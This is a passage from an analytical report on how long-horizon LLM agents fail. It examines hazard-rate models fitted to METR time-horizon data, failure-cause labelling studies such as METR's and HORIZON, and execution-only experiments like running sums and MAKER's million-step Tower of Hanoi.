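This disadvantage disappears if recovery also removes the error's influence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses an illustrative model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive.

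Those numbers agree with the simpler formula. If a contaminated run is five times as likely to become clean as to fail, it recovers five times in six. The chance of a fatal error is then 0.03 × 1/6, or 0.5% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.995^100, or about 61%. How much recovery helps therefore depends on whether a repaired error still affects what the model does next.

Actual runs may split more sharply into successes and failures than either illustration suggests. *The Horizon Gap* describes results from Vending-Bench, a test where agents run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly linked to the context window filling up. A small constant error rate would not produce this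 split by itself, but strong self-conditioning could.

### Which further measurements would identify the cause

If the simple formula were exactly right, the 50% and 80% horizons in steps would be enough to calculate q and the fatal-error rate e(1 − r), but not to separate e from r. To do that, an evaluator has to count the errors in the transcripts, including those the agent repaired, and calculate the fraction repaired. Counting the steps each agent takes on the same tasks shows whether the newer agent has more efficient plans. That count should come from successful runs or successful stretches of work, because repeated failures also add steps.

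Two interventions test the remaining possibilities. Giving both agents the same workable plan removes differences in q and plan length, so any remaining gap comes from execution, recovery or self-conditioning. Replacing an agent's record with a healed history, in which all the earlier answers are correct, shows how much its past errors raise its error rate.

Repeated runs of the same task also help. *Capable but Unreliable* describes two models that both succeed in a third of their runs. The first succeeds every time on a third of the tasks and never on the rest, while the second succeeds once in three attempts on every task. The first probably lacks a workable plan or some knowledge for the tasks it fails, while the second can do every task but is unreliable. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) concludes that repeated runs can identify how the risk of failure changes within a task,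 which time-horizon curves cannot.

Three runs per task are too few to sort individual tasks this way. In Lee's data, 65% of the combinations of model and task failed all three times. But an agent that can do a task and slips in nine out of ten attempts would also fail all three runs 73% of the time. Mixed results are ambiguous too, since the agent may have slipped in the failed runs or happened to choose a bad plan. An evaluator can tell these apart by checking whether the failed runs began with the same plan as the successful ones.

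## What success rates at different task lengths reveal

METR has measured how often each agent succeeds on tasks that take humans anywhere from a few seconds to a day or more. Several analysts have tried to use the way success rates decline with task length to infer why agents fail. They don't need new experiments to do this, because METR has released the results of individual runs.

### Ord's half-life

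In May 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a very simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a human would need for the task, however much of it the agent has already done. The chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate. If it has a constant value λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is

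S(t) = e^(−λt)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This curve has one fitted number for each agent, compared with two for METR's, but Ord judged by eye that it fitted six agents about as well.

Ord took this as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them can end the run. This is the compounding formula from the previous section, with task length measured in human minutes instead of steps.

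A constant hazard doesn't show that agents recover poorly from mistakes, although Ord drew that inference too. An agent that repairs nine errors in ten throughout its run has a hazard one-tenth that of an otherwise identical agent that repairs none, but its hazard is still constant, so its success rate still declines exponentially with task length.

The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 50% horizon will be 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across AI models, METR found a ratio of roughly 5. The model fits the people METR timed less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20% of them.

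### Hamilton's falling hazard

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change with task length:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s is the task length at which the success rate has fallen to 37%. The shape κ (kappa) sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. The hazard rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. At κ = 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

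Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had about 0.37. More capable models had a better scale parameter, meaning a much lower hazard overall, but not a consistently lower κ, which is the shape parameter. After METR released new data, Hamilton found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had a scale similar to that of humans, although the human κ was still lower.

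The shape matters a lot for very short and very long tasks. The table compares three agents that all have a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Shape (κ) | Success on 6-minute tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 0.4% | 19 minutes |
| 0.6 | 84% | 9% | 9 minutes |
| 0.37 (the human value) | 74% | 22% | 3 minutes |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's result in February because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

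Ord says the models' κ values cluster around 0.6, while Hamilton's range from 0.6 to 0.9. Neither explains the difference. On a Weibull curve, the 50% horizon is 3.1^(1/κ) times the 80% horizon, which is 6.6 times at κ = 0.6 and 3.5 times at κ = 0.9. METR's rough ratio of 5 corresponds to a κ of about 0.7.

Estimates of κ for a single agent are too uncertain to explain why it can complete longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected it to have a low κ, closer to that of humans. Its estimated κ was instead similar to those of other models, which puzzled Ord, who suspected noise.

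The Weibull curve doesn't fit the data better overall than METR's logistic curve either. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models. METR (2026) used both to predict results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and they did about equally well. They differ most at high reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. But METR's curve also implies a falling hazard for most agents, so preferring it wouldn't be a reason to return to the half-life model.

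### Self-correction, or a mix of easy and hard tasks

Hamilton read the falling hazard as a sign that models overcome problems as they work instead of accumulating errors, and the lower human κ as a sign that people correct their errors better than models do. If that were right, we could measure recovery without reading transcripts. However, the hazard would also appear to fall if some tasks were harder than others of the same length, as Ord had pointed out in a footnote to the original paper.

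Suppose that at every length half of the tasks are hard, with 2 failures per hour, and half are easy, with 0.2. The hazard within each task is constant, so the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works. At the start, the average hazard is 1.1 failures per hour. After two hours, 67% of the runs on easy tasks are still going, but only 2% of the runs on hard ones. Nearly all the remaining runs are on easy tasks, so the average hazard is about 0.25. An analyst who fitted one curve to all the tasks would see the hazard fall by more than three-quarters. This agent's 50% horizon would be 54 minutes and its 80% horizon 13 minutes, a ratio of 4.1, which is within the range METR observes.

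*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves more generally that if tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with a fitted κ of 0.6 is compatible with any true κ of 0.6 or higher. The hazard within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, but the fitted κ was still 0.53.

The same objection applies to the human figure, probably more strongly, because METR pooled results from people of different abilities, whereas each model has its own curve. Mixing strong and weak engineers makes the hazard appear to fall even if no individual's hazard does, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 is poor evidence that people recover better than models do.

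Errors in the human times also make the decline look more gradual. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR's note roughly corrects for these errors, the ratio of Claude Opus 4.6's horizons falls from about 10 to 6, which is equivalent to raising κ from about 0.5 to 0.63.

The 80% horizon also depends heavily on how an analyst treats differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) modeled each task as having its own difficulty beyond what its length predicts. Under this model, the 80% horizon for a task of typical difficulty differed by about a factor of ten from the 80% horizon for the whole mix of tasks.

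### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can avoid the mixture problem. If a task of length t has a constant hazard λ, two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard. This holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. If the hazard is constant within tasks, the length at which both runs succeed half the time should therefore be half the ordinary 50% horizon. It should be shorter than that if the hazard falls within tasks, and longer if it rises.

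*Within-task hazards of AI agents* estimates that GPT-5's horizon on METR's older suite, the task length at which one run succeeds half the time, is 121 minutes. Its estimate of the hazard's shape implies that two runs both succeed half the time at about 100 minutes. A constant hazard would put that length at 60 minutes, so GPT-5 repeats its successes more consistently than a constant or falling hazard would allow.

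The paper's main analyses show no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older suite, the hazard appears to rise for the five strongest models. In the newer suite, it also appears to rise for most of the strongest models when the analysis includes every task, but it doesn't clearly rise for any of them when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed completing.

The hazard would rise if errors made further errors more likely, but it could also rise because a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. The estimate also assumes that runs are independent. If a shared factor, such as a fault in the test environment, makes runs of the same task succeed or fail together, the hazard will appear to rise when it doesn't. At the least, these results remove most of the support for the idea that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes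 on.

### Longer tasks are different tasks

All these methods treat a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never tests this assumption, because no task in its suite appears at two lengths. An agent might fail more often on two-hour tasks because they last longer, or because they require something that one-hour tasks don't.

Some difficulties don't grow with task length. An agent has to understand the instructions whether the task takes five minutes or five hours, which makes short tasks riskier per minute. Long tasks may also contain more repetition or offer more than one route to the answer. Any of these would make the hazard appear to fall, as would the plateau in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

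Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) show in *Beyond pass@1* how much the kind of work matters. They wrote 396 tasks in three fields and sorted them into four groups by estimated human time. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. In the plain harness, average success fell from 76% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. All ten models did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but six did better on the longest tasks than on those of 30 to 120 minutes.

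Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit for each subtask completed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The score for software halves, while the score for document processing hardly changes. This is probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, because the agent can write a short program to do what a person does line by line. Software tasks that take a person the same time need 15 to 25. A single failure rate per minute of human time would therefore describe neither field well, and the success curve for a suite that combined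 them would depend on the proportion of each type of task.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, which would suggest that one error leads to another. One of their examples is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks, those of at most five minutes. They treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long, so they predict a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, but the model achieved only 22%. However, the longer tasks are at least six times as long, and at six times the length the predicted rate is 19%, slightly below what the model achieved.

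A factor of four is reasonable if length means tool calls, since a short software fix typically takes 4 to 6 calls. So this model's success rate falls faster than exponentially with tool calls, but slower than exponentially with human minutes. DeepSeek V3's risk of failure per human minute is far from constant. It completed 93% of the shortest tasks. If every task carried the same risk per minute, it would have completed at most 17% of those that take a human two hours or more, but it completed 80%.

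The runs that failed earliest suggest that the longer tasks were harder from the beginning. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing one subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues see this too as evidence that errors cause further errors. However, the first subtask was usually the easiest, and a run that fails there has had less opportunity to accumulate errors than one that fails near the end. Harder tasks are the simpler explanation, although the first subtask of a long task may itself be long enough for errors to accumulate.

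### What the curves say about errors and planning

Horizons seem to have grown fairly uniformly across success rates. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Ord argues in the web version of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that if every horizon doubles, the hazard must have halved at every length, whatever the shape of the curve.

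That is true only if the hazard is constant. On a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, cutting the hazard by a third at every length doubles every horizon, and a sixteenfold rise needs a fivefold cut. On METR's own curve, the reduction varies with task length. With the β of 0.86 from the earlier example, doubling every horizon means cutting the hazard by 45% on very short tasks but by only 10% on tasks eight times as long as the old horizon. Whether errors have become rarer by the same factor at every length therefore depends on which curve we assume, and we can't tell from the data which one is right.

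It is also unclear whether the 50% and 80% horizons of recent models have grown at the same rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* fits slopes to the newer suite that imply a 50% horizon 4.6 times the 80% horizon for OpenAI's o3, 5.7 times for GPT-5 and 9.8 times for Claude Opus 4.6. Taken at face value, these ratios would suggest that newer models have gained more on long tasks than in reliability on shorter ones, though much of Opus 4.6's ratio comes from noisy human times and a few failures on very easy tasks. METR found that giving all models the same slope predicted unseen results better than fitting each model's slope separately, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this. A common slope means that horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, so equal growth remains the better working assumption.

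Even perfectly uniform growth would not show that agents carry out their steps more reliably, since shorter plans can have the same effect. Better planning could also turn hard tasks into easy ones. In the example with equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, suppose that a newer agent finds a good approach to half of the hard tasks, which then become as safe as the easy ones. Now compare that with an agent that plans as before but fails half as often per hour on every task:

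| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 54 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Better plans for half the hard tasks | 124 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Half the failures per hour on every task | 108 minutes | 26 minutes |

Each change roughly doubles both horizons, and the differences between the results are well within METR's margins of error. An evaluator therefore could not use METR's data to tell these two agents apart, and would have to read the older agent's failed runs instead.

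## Sorting failed runs by cause

An evaluator can look for the cause of a gain by reading failed runs and labelling each one with the reason it failed. The evaluator takes a random sample of failed runs from an older agent and a newer one, and defines categories that don't overlap, so that every run gets exactly one label. At least two people label the runs independently, ideally without knowing which agent produced them. If their labels mostly agree, the evaluator compares the counts for the two agents.

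Two people who both call most failures "bad plan" will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two labellers agree on 80% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6.

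### METR's 63 failed runs

METR made a comparison of this kind for its March 2025 paper on time horizons. Kwa and colleagues sampled 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106, a model from November 2023, and 32 by o1, and labelled them by hand:

| Cause | Definition | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or tool choice | The high-level plan looks unworkable, or the chosen tools could not carry it out | 4 | 6 |
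| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | A mistaken calculation or inference at a crucial step | 6 | 7 |
| Premature abandonment | The agent stops partway and submits nonsense or unchecked work | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | The agent keeps doing something that doesn't work and tries nothing else | 12 | 2 |
| Other | | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 31 | 32 |

Repeated failed actions fell from 39% of failures to 6%. If the two models had the same underlying share, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 400 comparisons. The changes in planning and reasoning are far too small to interpret. Premature abandonment doubled, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about once in 14 comparisons. METR suggests the increase may reflect the harder tasks on which o1 failed, or a peculiarity of o1.

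These categories only partly match the four explanations for longer horizons. An agent that stops repeating a failed command has become either better at recovery or less prone to self-conditioning. Wrong reasoning can spoil a plan or a single step. Premature abandonment also fits more than one explanation. METR says agents that abandoned tasks early often submitted an answer before looking at all the relevant code. That is poor planning, but a final check might also have led them to fix the mistake.

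The two models also ran in different harnesses. GPT-4's harness carried out whatever command the model wrote. METR ran o1 in Triframe because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. Triframe has the model propose six commands and carries out the top-rated one. A failed command has to outscore five alternatives before the agent repeats it, so Triframe may account for part of the fall from 12 to 2.

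METR also had contractors read every model's runs on five groups of tasks where newer models did much better, including cybersecurity contests and machine-learning training. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo put a stray backslash in a Python file, tried many times to fix it and gave up. On the same task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet botched several edits to a file, but then rewrote the whole file and succeeded. Other examples involve tool use more than recovery from errors. GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script with a separate command for every line, while o1-preview edited files efficiently and so had fewer chances to make mistakes. METR didn't count the examples of each kind of improvement, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

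### Why shares of failures are not failure rates

METR originally estimated GPT-4's time horizon at about 9 minutes and o1's at 39. The runs that o1 failed therefore came from harder tasks, as METR notes under its table. This makes each cause's share of failures misleading, because a cause can become rarer while making up more of the remaining failures.

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks. Some runs fail early because the agent gets stuck repeating a command. The others continue until the agent's plan either works or doesn't:

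| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck repeating a command | 60 | 18 |
| Failed because of a bad plan | 20 | 12 |
| Succeeded | 20 | 70 |
| Bad plans as a share of failures | 25% | 40% |

The newer agent has fewer planning failures, 12, down from 20, but their share of all failures rises from 25% to 40%. An evaluator who saw only the shares might conclude that its planning had worsened.

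The number of planning failures can be misleading too, because an agent that fails less often early on has more chances to fail later for other reasons. The older agent's plans were tested in only 40 runs, and half of them failed. The newer agent's plans were tested in 82. If 30% of those had failed, the newer agent would have had about 25 planning failures to the older agent's 20, even though its plans were better.

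The rate at which a cause ruins runs is its share of failures multiplied by the agent's overall failure rate. In METR's sample, planning failures made up 13% of GPT-4's failures and 19% of o1's, so they became rarer per run only if o1's overall failure rate was less than about 69% of GPT-4's. That threshold is very uncertain because the sample contains only four planning failures for GPT-4 and six for o1. The result for repeated actions is much more robust. Their share of failures fell about sixfold, so their rate per run fell at least about sixfold too, unless o1 failed more often overall than GPT-4.

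Reading only failed runs also misses bad plans in runs that succeeded. In one METR task, the instructions told agents that they could read about a programming interface in a local file. Even agents that succeeded typically began by guessing how the interface worked, and read the file only after an error. A table of failures would leave out this poor planning because the agents recovered from it.

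A fairer comparison would run both agents on the same tasks and report failures per attempt, along with the number of runs in which each kind of failure could have occurred. The most informative runs are probably those on tasks that the older agent failed and the newer one completed. An evaluator can read both agents' runs side by side to check whether the newer agent avoided the mistake that made the older one fail, or made it and recovered.

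### How METR explained the gains, and how a later review retold it

METR's explanation of the growth in horizons varies between versions of its paper and between parts of the same version:

| Passage | What METR credits |
|---|---|
| Abstract, March 2025 | Mainly reliability and adapting to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use |
| Abstract, later version | Mainly reliability, adapting to mistakes, reasoning and tool use, in a single list |
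| Introduction, both versions | Reasoning, tool use, and reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks |
| Qualitative section, both versions | Tool use, adapting to mistakes, and reasoning or writing code |

In its first abstract, METR put reliability and adaptation ahead of reasoning and tool use, but the later abstract gives all four equal weight. The introduction puts reasoning first and doesn't mention adapting to mistakes. The qualitative section, which presents the evidence, doesn't list reliability as a separate improvement.

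The failure table clearly supports only adaptation to mistakes as a cause of the gains. Reasoning failures went from 6 to 7, and the table has no separate category for tool use or general reliability. None of the four passages names planning as a cause, but the sample had only ten planning failures in total, too few to rule it out.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a later synthesis of 27 papers published in July, says METR attributes the growth primarily to reliability and error recovery "rather than to raw reasoning or tool-use ability alone". The March 2025 abstract is similar, but it lists contributing factors without contrasting them. The review then uses METR's statement to support the idea that most agents can't detect and undo an early error, so one mistake spoils the rest of a long run.

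METR's labelled runs stop at o1, before horizons grew from one hour to 16 hours, so its finding doesn't show that execution and recovery, rather than planning, explain that growth.

### HORIZON: longer tasks made from solved ones

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that planning errors are the main reason agents fail on long tasks. They introduced a benchmark called HORIZON, which covers websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on more than 700 tasks and collected 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed.

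HORIZON measures a task's length by the minimum number of effective actions it requires, so an agent's wasted steps don't make a task longer. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions. Wang and colleagues extended tasks in depth by adding steps that the agent can't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. They also extended tasks in breadth by joining several independent tasks into one. For example, a shopping agent might have to summarise reviews of a brush, then report the cost of its latest cancelled order and its latest pending order.

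The web and operating-system tasks started from ones that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in a baseline run. This is a strength of the design, because agents are less likely to fail the longer versions for lack of specialist knowledge.

As the robot tasks grew longer, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest level to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. If each part of a task failed independently at the shortest level's rate, a task would need about a dozen parts for success to drop to 41%, but the simulated scene contained only three cubes. So combining the parts seems to cause additional failures. In one example, the robot grasped a cube and then tried to pick up another with the same gripper.

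To find the causes, a language model acting as a judge assigned the failures to seven categories. These were planning errors, misunderstood instructions, problems with the environment, false assumptions, forgotten constraints, memory limits and accumulated errors. Planning errors were the largest category in every field:

| Field | Failed runs | Planning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% |
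| Databases | 53 | 79.3% |
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% |
| Operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% |

Planning errors made up 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's. These shares by model imply that planning errors caused 57% of all failures, but the shares by field imply 51%. One caption also attributes the results to the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A larger problem is that HORIZON has no category for execution, so it can't be used to compare planning failures with execution failures. Its definition of a planning error includes choosing or carrying out a wrong action "despite having an appropriate high-level plan". Syntax errors and mistyped options therefore count as planning errors, although they are execution errors as this report uses the term.

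The set-up also biases the count towards planning errors in two of the four fields. For the robot tasks, the model writes a complete list of actions in advance and the simulator carries it out, so almost any failure has to be a fault in the plan. For the databases, part of the harness runs each query and repairs syntax and execution errors before the final answer, so the failure count misses many slips. The web result is harder to dismiss because those agents act one step at a time, but it too mixes bad plans with slips.

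Some failures to recover are probably counted in other categories. The environment category, which accounts for 32.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, includes outside disturbances such as a slow page. It also includes cases where an agent believes a command worked when it didn't, and so misses a chance to recover.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, and that stronger base models alone are unlikely to fix them. However, they report the shares by field and model, not by task length, so the shares don't demonstrate the shift. The study also compares two models from 2025, not an older model with its successor, so it is evidence about what makes long tasks difficult for those models, not about why newer agents can complete longer ones.

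### One wrong action, three labels

Even careful labellers can disagree about the cause of a failure. Two experts independently labelled 40 of HORIZON's failed runs, with a κ of 0.61. If chance agreement was about 40%, as the overall category shares roughly imply, they disagreed on about nine runs. The judge's agreement with one human was higher, at 0.84. That suggests the judge applied the categories much as that person did, but it doesn't show which expert was right when the two disagreed.

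In the invoice example, suppose the agent changes the rounding in the invoice template, sees several tests fail and submits its work anyway. One labeller might call this a bad plan, because the fault was in the currency conversion. Another might call it a slip, if the agent meant to open the conversion file and picked one with a similar name. A third might call it a missed correction, because the failing tests gave the agent a chance to notice the problem. This third label can apply alongside either of the others, but choosing between a bad plan and a slip requires knowing what the agent intended, which may not be clear from the transcript.

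Researchers classify similar kinds of repetition differently. METR has a separate category for repeating failed actions. HORIZON gives an agent that keeps clicking a broken element as an example of accumulated errors. Wang and colleagues called it a planning error when two agents relayed messages to each other endlessly. One tool-use taxonomy that Albayaydh and colleagues review treats repeated calls as an error in using tools. An evaluator who combined these studies could wrongly conclude that repetition had become more or less common when only the labels had changed.

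When a failed run has several causes, the rule for choosing one can matter more than how the causes are defined. Suppose that, of 100 failed runs, 50 contain both a bad plan and a warning that the agent later ignored, 20 contain only a bad plan, and 30 contain only an ignored warning. A labeller who always picks the earliest mistake will attribute 70% of the failures to planning, while one who always picks the last missed opportunity will attribute 20%.

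HORIZON labels its worked examples by the cause closest to the point where the run went wrong, checking for environment problems before planning errors. This rule makes accumulated errors hard to detect, because each error in the chain has a more immediate cause. The judge attributed almost no failures to accumulated errors (0.1% in the operating-system tasks). If the judge followed a similar rule, this result is very weak evidence against self-conditioning.

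Evaluators can reduce the ambiguity by recording every mistake in a run, when it occurred and whether the agent repaired it, instead of choosing one label. They can also restart a failed run from just before the disputed action and change one thing at a time. In the invoice example, they could tell the agent where the fault is, open the intended file for it, or stop it from submitting while tests are failing. If more than one of these changes makes the run succeed, the failure had no single cause, and giving it only one label would be partly arbitrary.

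## Giving the agent the plan and measuring execution alone

If an evaluator gives an agent a correct plan and all the knowledge it needs, bad planning and ignorance can't explain a failure. In the invoice example, the evaluator could tell the older agent to open the currency-conversion file, correct the rounding in a named function and rerun the tests. If the agent now fixes the bug, it failed before because it lacked the plan or the knowledge. If it edits the wrong line and submits its work anyway, the problem is execution or recovery.

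Plans for real work usually leave some decisions to the agent, so the experiments that best isolate execution use artificial tasks whose steps are so simple that the agent has nothing to decide.

The idea came out of a dispute about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, long before they ran out of context, and took this as a sign of limited reasoning. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models evidently knew the method, because they followed it correctly for many moves before slipping. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*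 (2025) supports them with a preliminary test in which several models did very well when asked for a program that solves 15 disks. The models may have memorised that program, but that would still mean they knew the method. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move came after about 40. A model that slips on one move in 60 would typically make its first mistake at about that point, however long the puzzle was. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) adds that some of the puzzles in Apple's tests had no solution, so failures on those are not evidence for either side.

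### A running sum with nothing to plan

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues replaced the puzzle with an addition task. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the evaluator names a word, and the model looks up the word's number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The dictionary supplies the knowledge, and the sequence of words is the plan because it determines what to look up and in what order.

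Here are three turns that use entries from their prompt, with a correct run and a run that contains one slip:

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Total after a slip in turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 |

In the last column, the model gets the subtraction wrong in turn 2, then correctly takes 64 from its own wrong total in turn 3. Sinha and colleagues count turn 3 as correct for per-turn accuracy because the update itself was right, but for task accuracy they count the run as failed from turn 2 onwards.

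The tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model did 100 runs and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. By the compounding formula, it averaged at most about 95.5% accuracy per turn over that stretch. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, partly because the models' own errors accumulated in the record.

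The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when Sinha and colleagues asked only for the lookup or only for the sum of two numbers, so the arithmetic was not the difficulty. When the researchers supplied each number and asked for the running total, accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when the model also had to look up the number. The models seem to have trouble keeping track of a changing total while doing something else. Badly formatted answers were a minor cause of failure, except in Qwen3-8B, which often put its working in the space reserved for the answer.

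Larger models lasted for more turns in both families, even though most of the smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first turn. The dictionary contained everything a model needed to know, so the larger models' advantage did not come from knowing more. A larger model can therefore complete longer tasks purely because it executes more reliably.

### What written reasoning adds

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, managed no more than six. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, managed over 100. The last column of the table gives the error rate that each score would imply if every step were equally risky:

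| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 step in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 step in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 step in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 step in 540 |

GPT-5 went five times as far as Claude Sonnet 4, but on this assumption their accuracy per step differs by only about 0.04 percentage points. These results are for models from 2025 and don't cover the models that later reached horizons of 12 or 16 hours.

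Written reasoning helped greatly on a task that involves no planning, probably because the model could write down intermediate totals instead of computing the answer all at once. So when a reasoning model has a longer horizon than its predecessor, we can't assume that it plans better, since it may just be using the text to keep track of intermediate results. Spending the same number of tokens on many separate direct answers and taking the most common one helped Gemma3-12B only slightly, so the benefit comes from working through the steps in order rather than from extra computation alone.

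Even on this simple task, the horizon depends on how the evaluator divides up the steps. With the total number of steps held constant, Qwen3-32B did worse when it had many turns with few words each, while Gemma3-12B did worst with an intermediate number of words per turn. A model could also, in theory, learn to add a whole list in parallel instead of one number at a time. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the single-turn test with chains of 2×2 matrix multiplications, which computer scientists generally believe are harder to process in parallel. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and they again did much better with it.

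The running sum is very different from an agent's real work. An agent with a command line would write a one-line program to do the addition and make no errors. Real tasks also have more than one good plan, so an agent can depart from the plan it was given and still be right. The scoring also ignores recovery. If the model in the example had corrected its error and reported −7 in turn 3, the run would still have counted as a failure. An agent that repairs half of its errors therefore gets the same horizon as one that repairs none, provided they make errors equally often.

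Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks. Their experiment shows that poor execution can limit the length of task a model completes, but not that better execution lengthened METR's time horizons. For example, an older agent that starts work in the wrong file would still fail if it cut its execution errors from one step in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

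### A million moves without an error

A better harness can also improve execution without changing the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) returns to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, calls the model separately for every move. Each call contains the method for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model gives the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next call. The model never receives a long record, and its error rate hardly changed as the number of disks increased.

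MAKER also takes a vote on every move. It keeps sampling answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p and, as the worst case, that all the wrong answers are identical. If the answers are independent, the right one wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With k = 1, this is just p. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, which made an error on roughly one move in 1,000. At that rate the formula gives:

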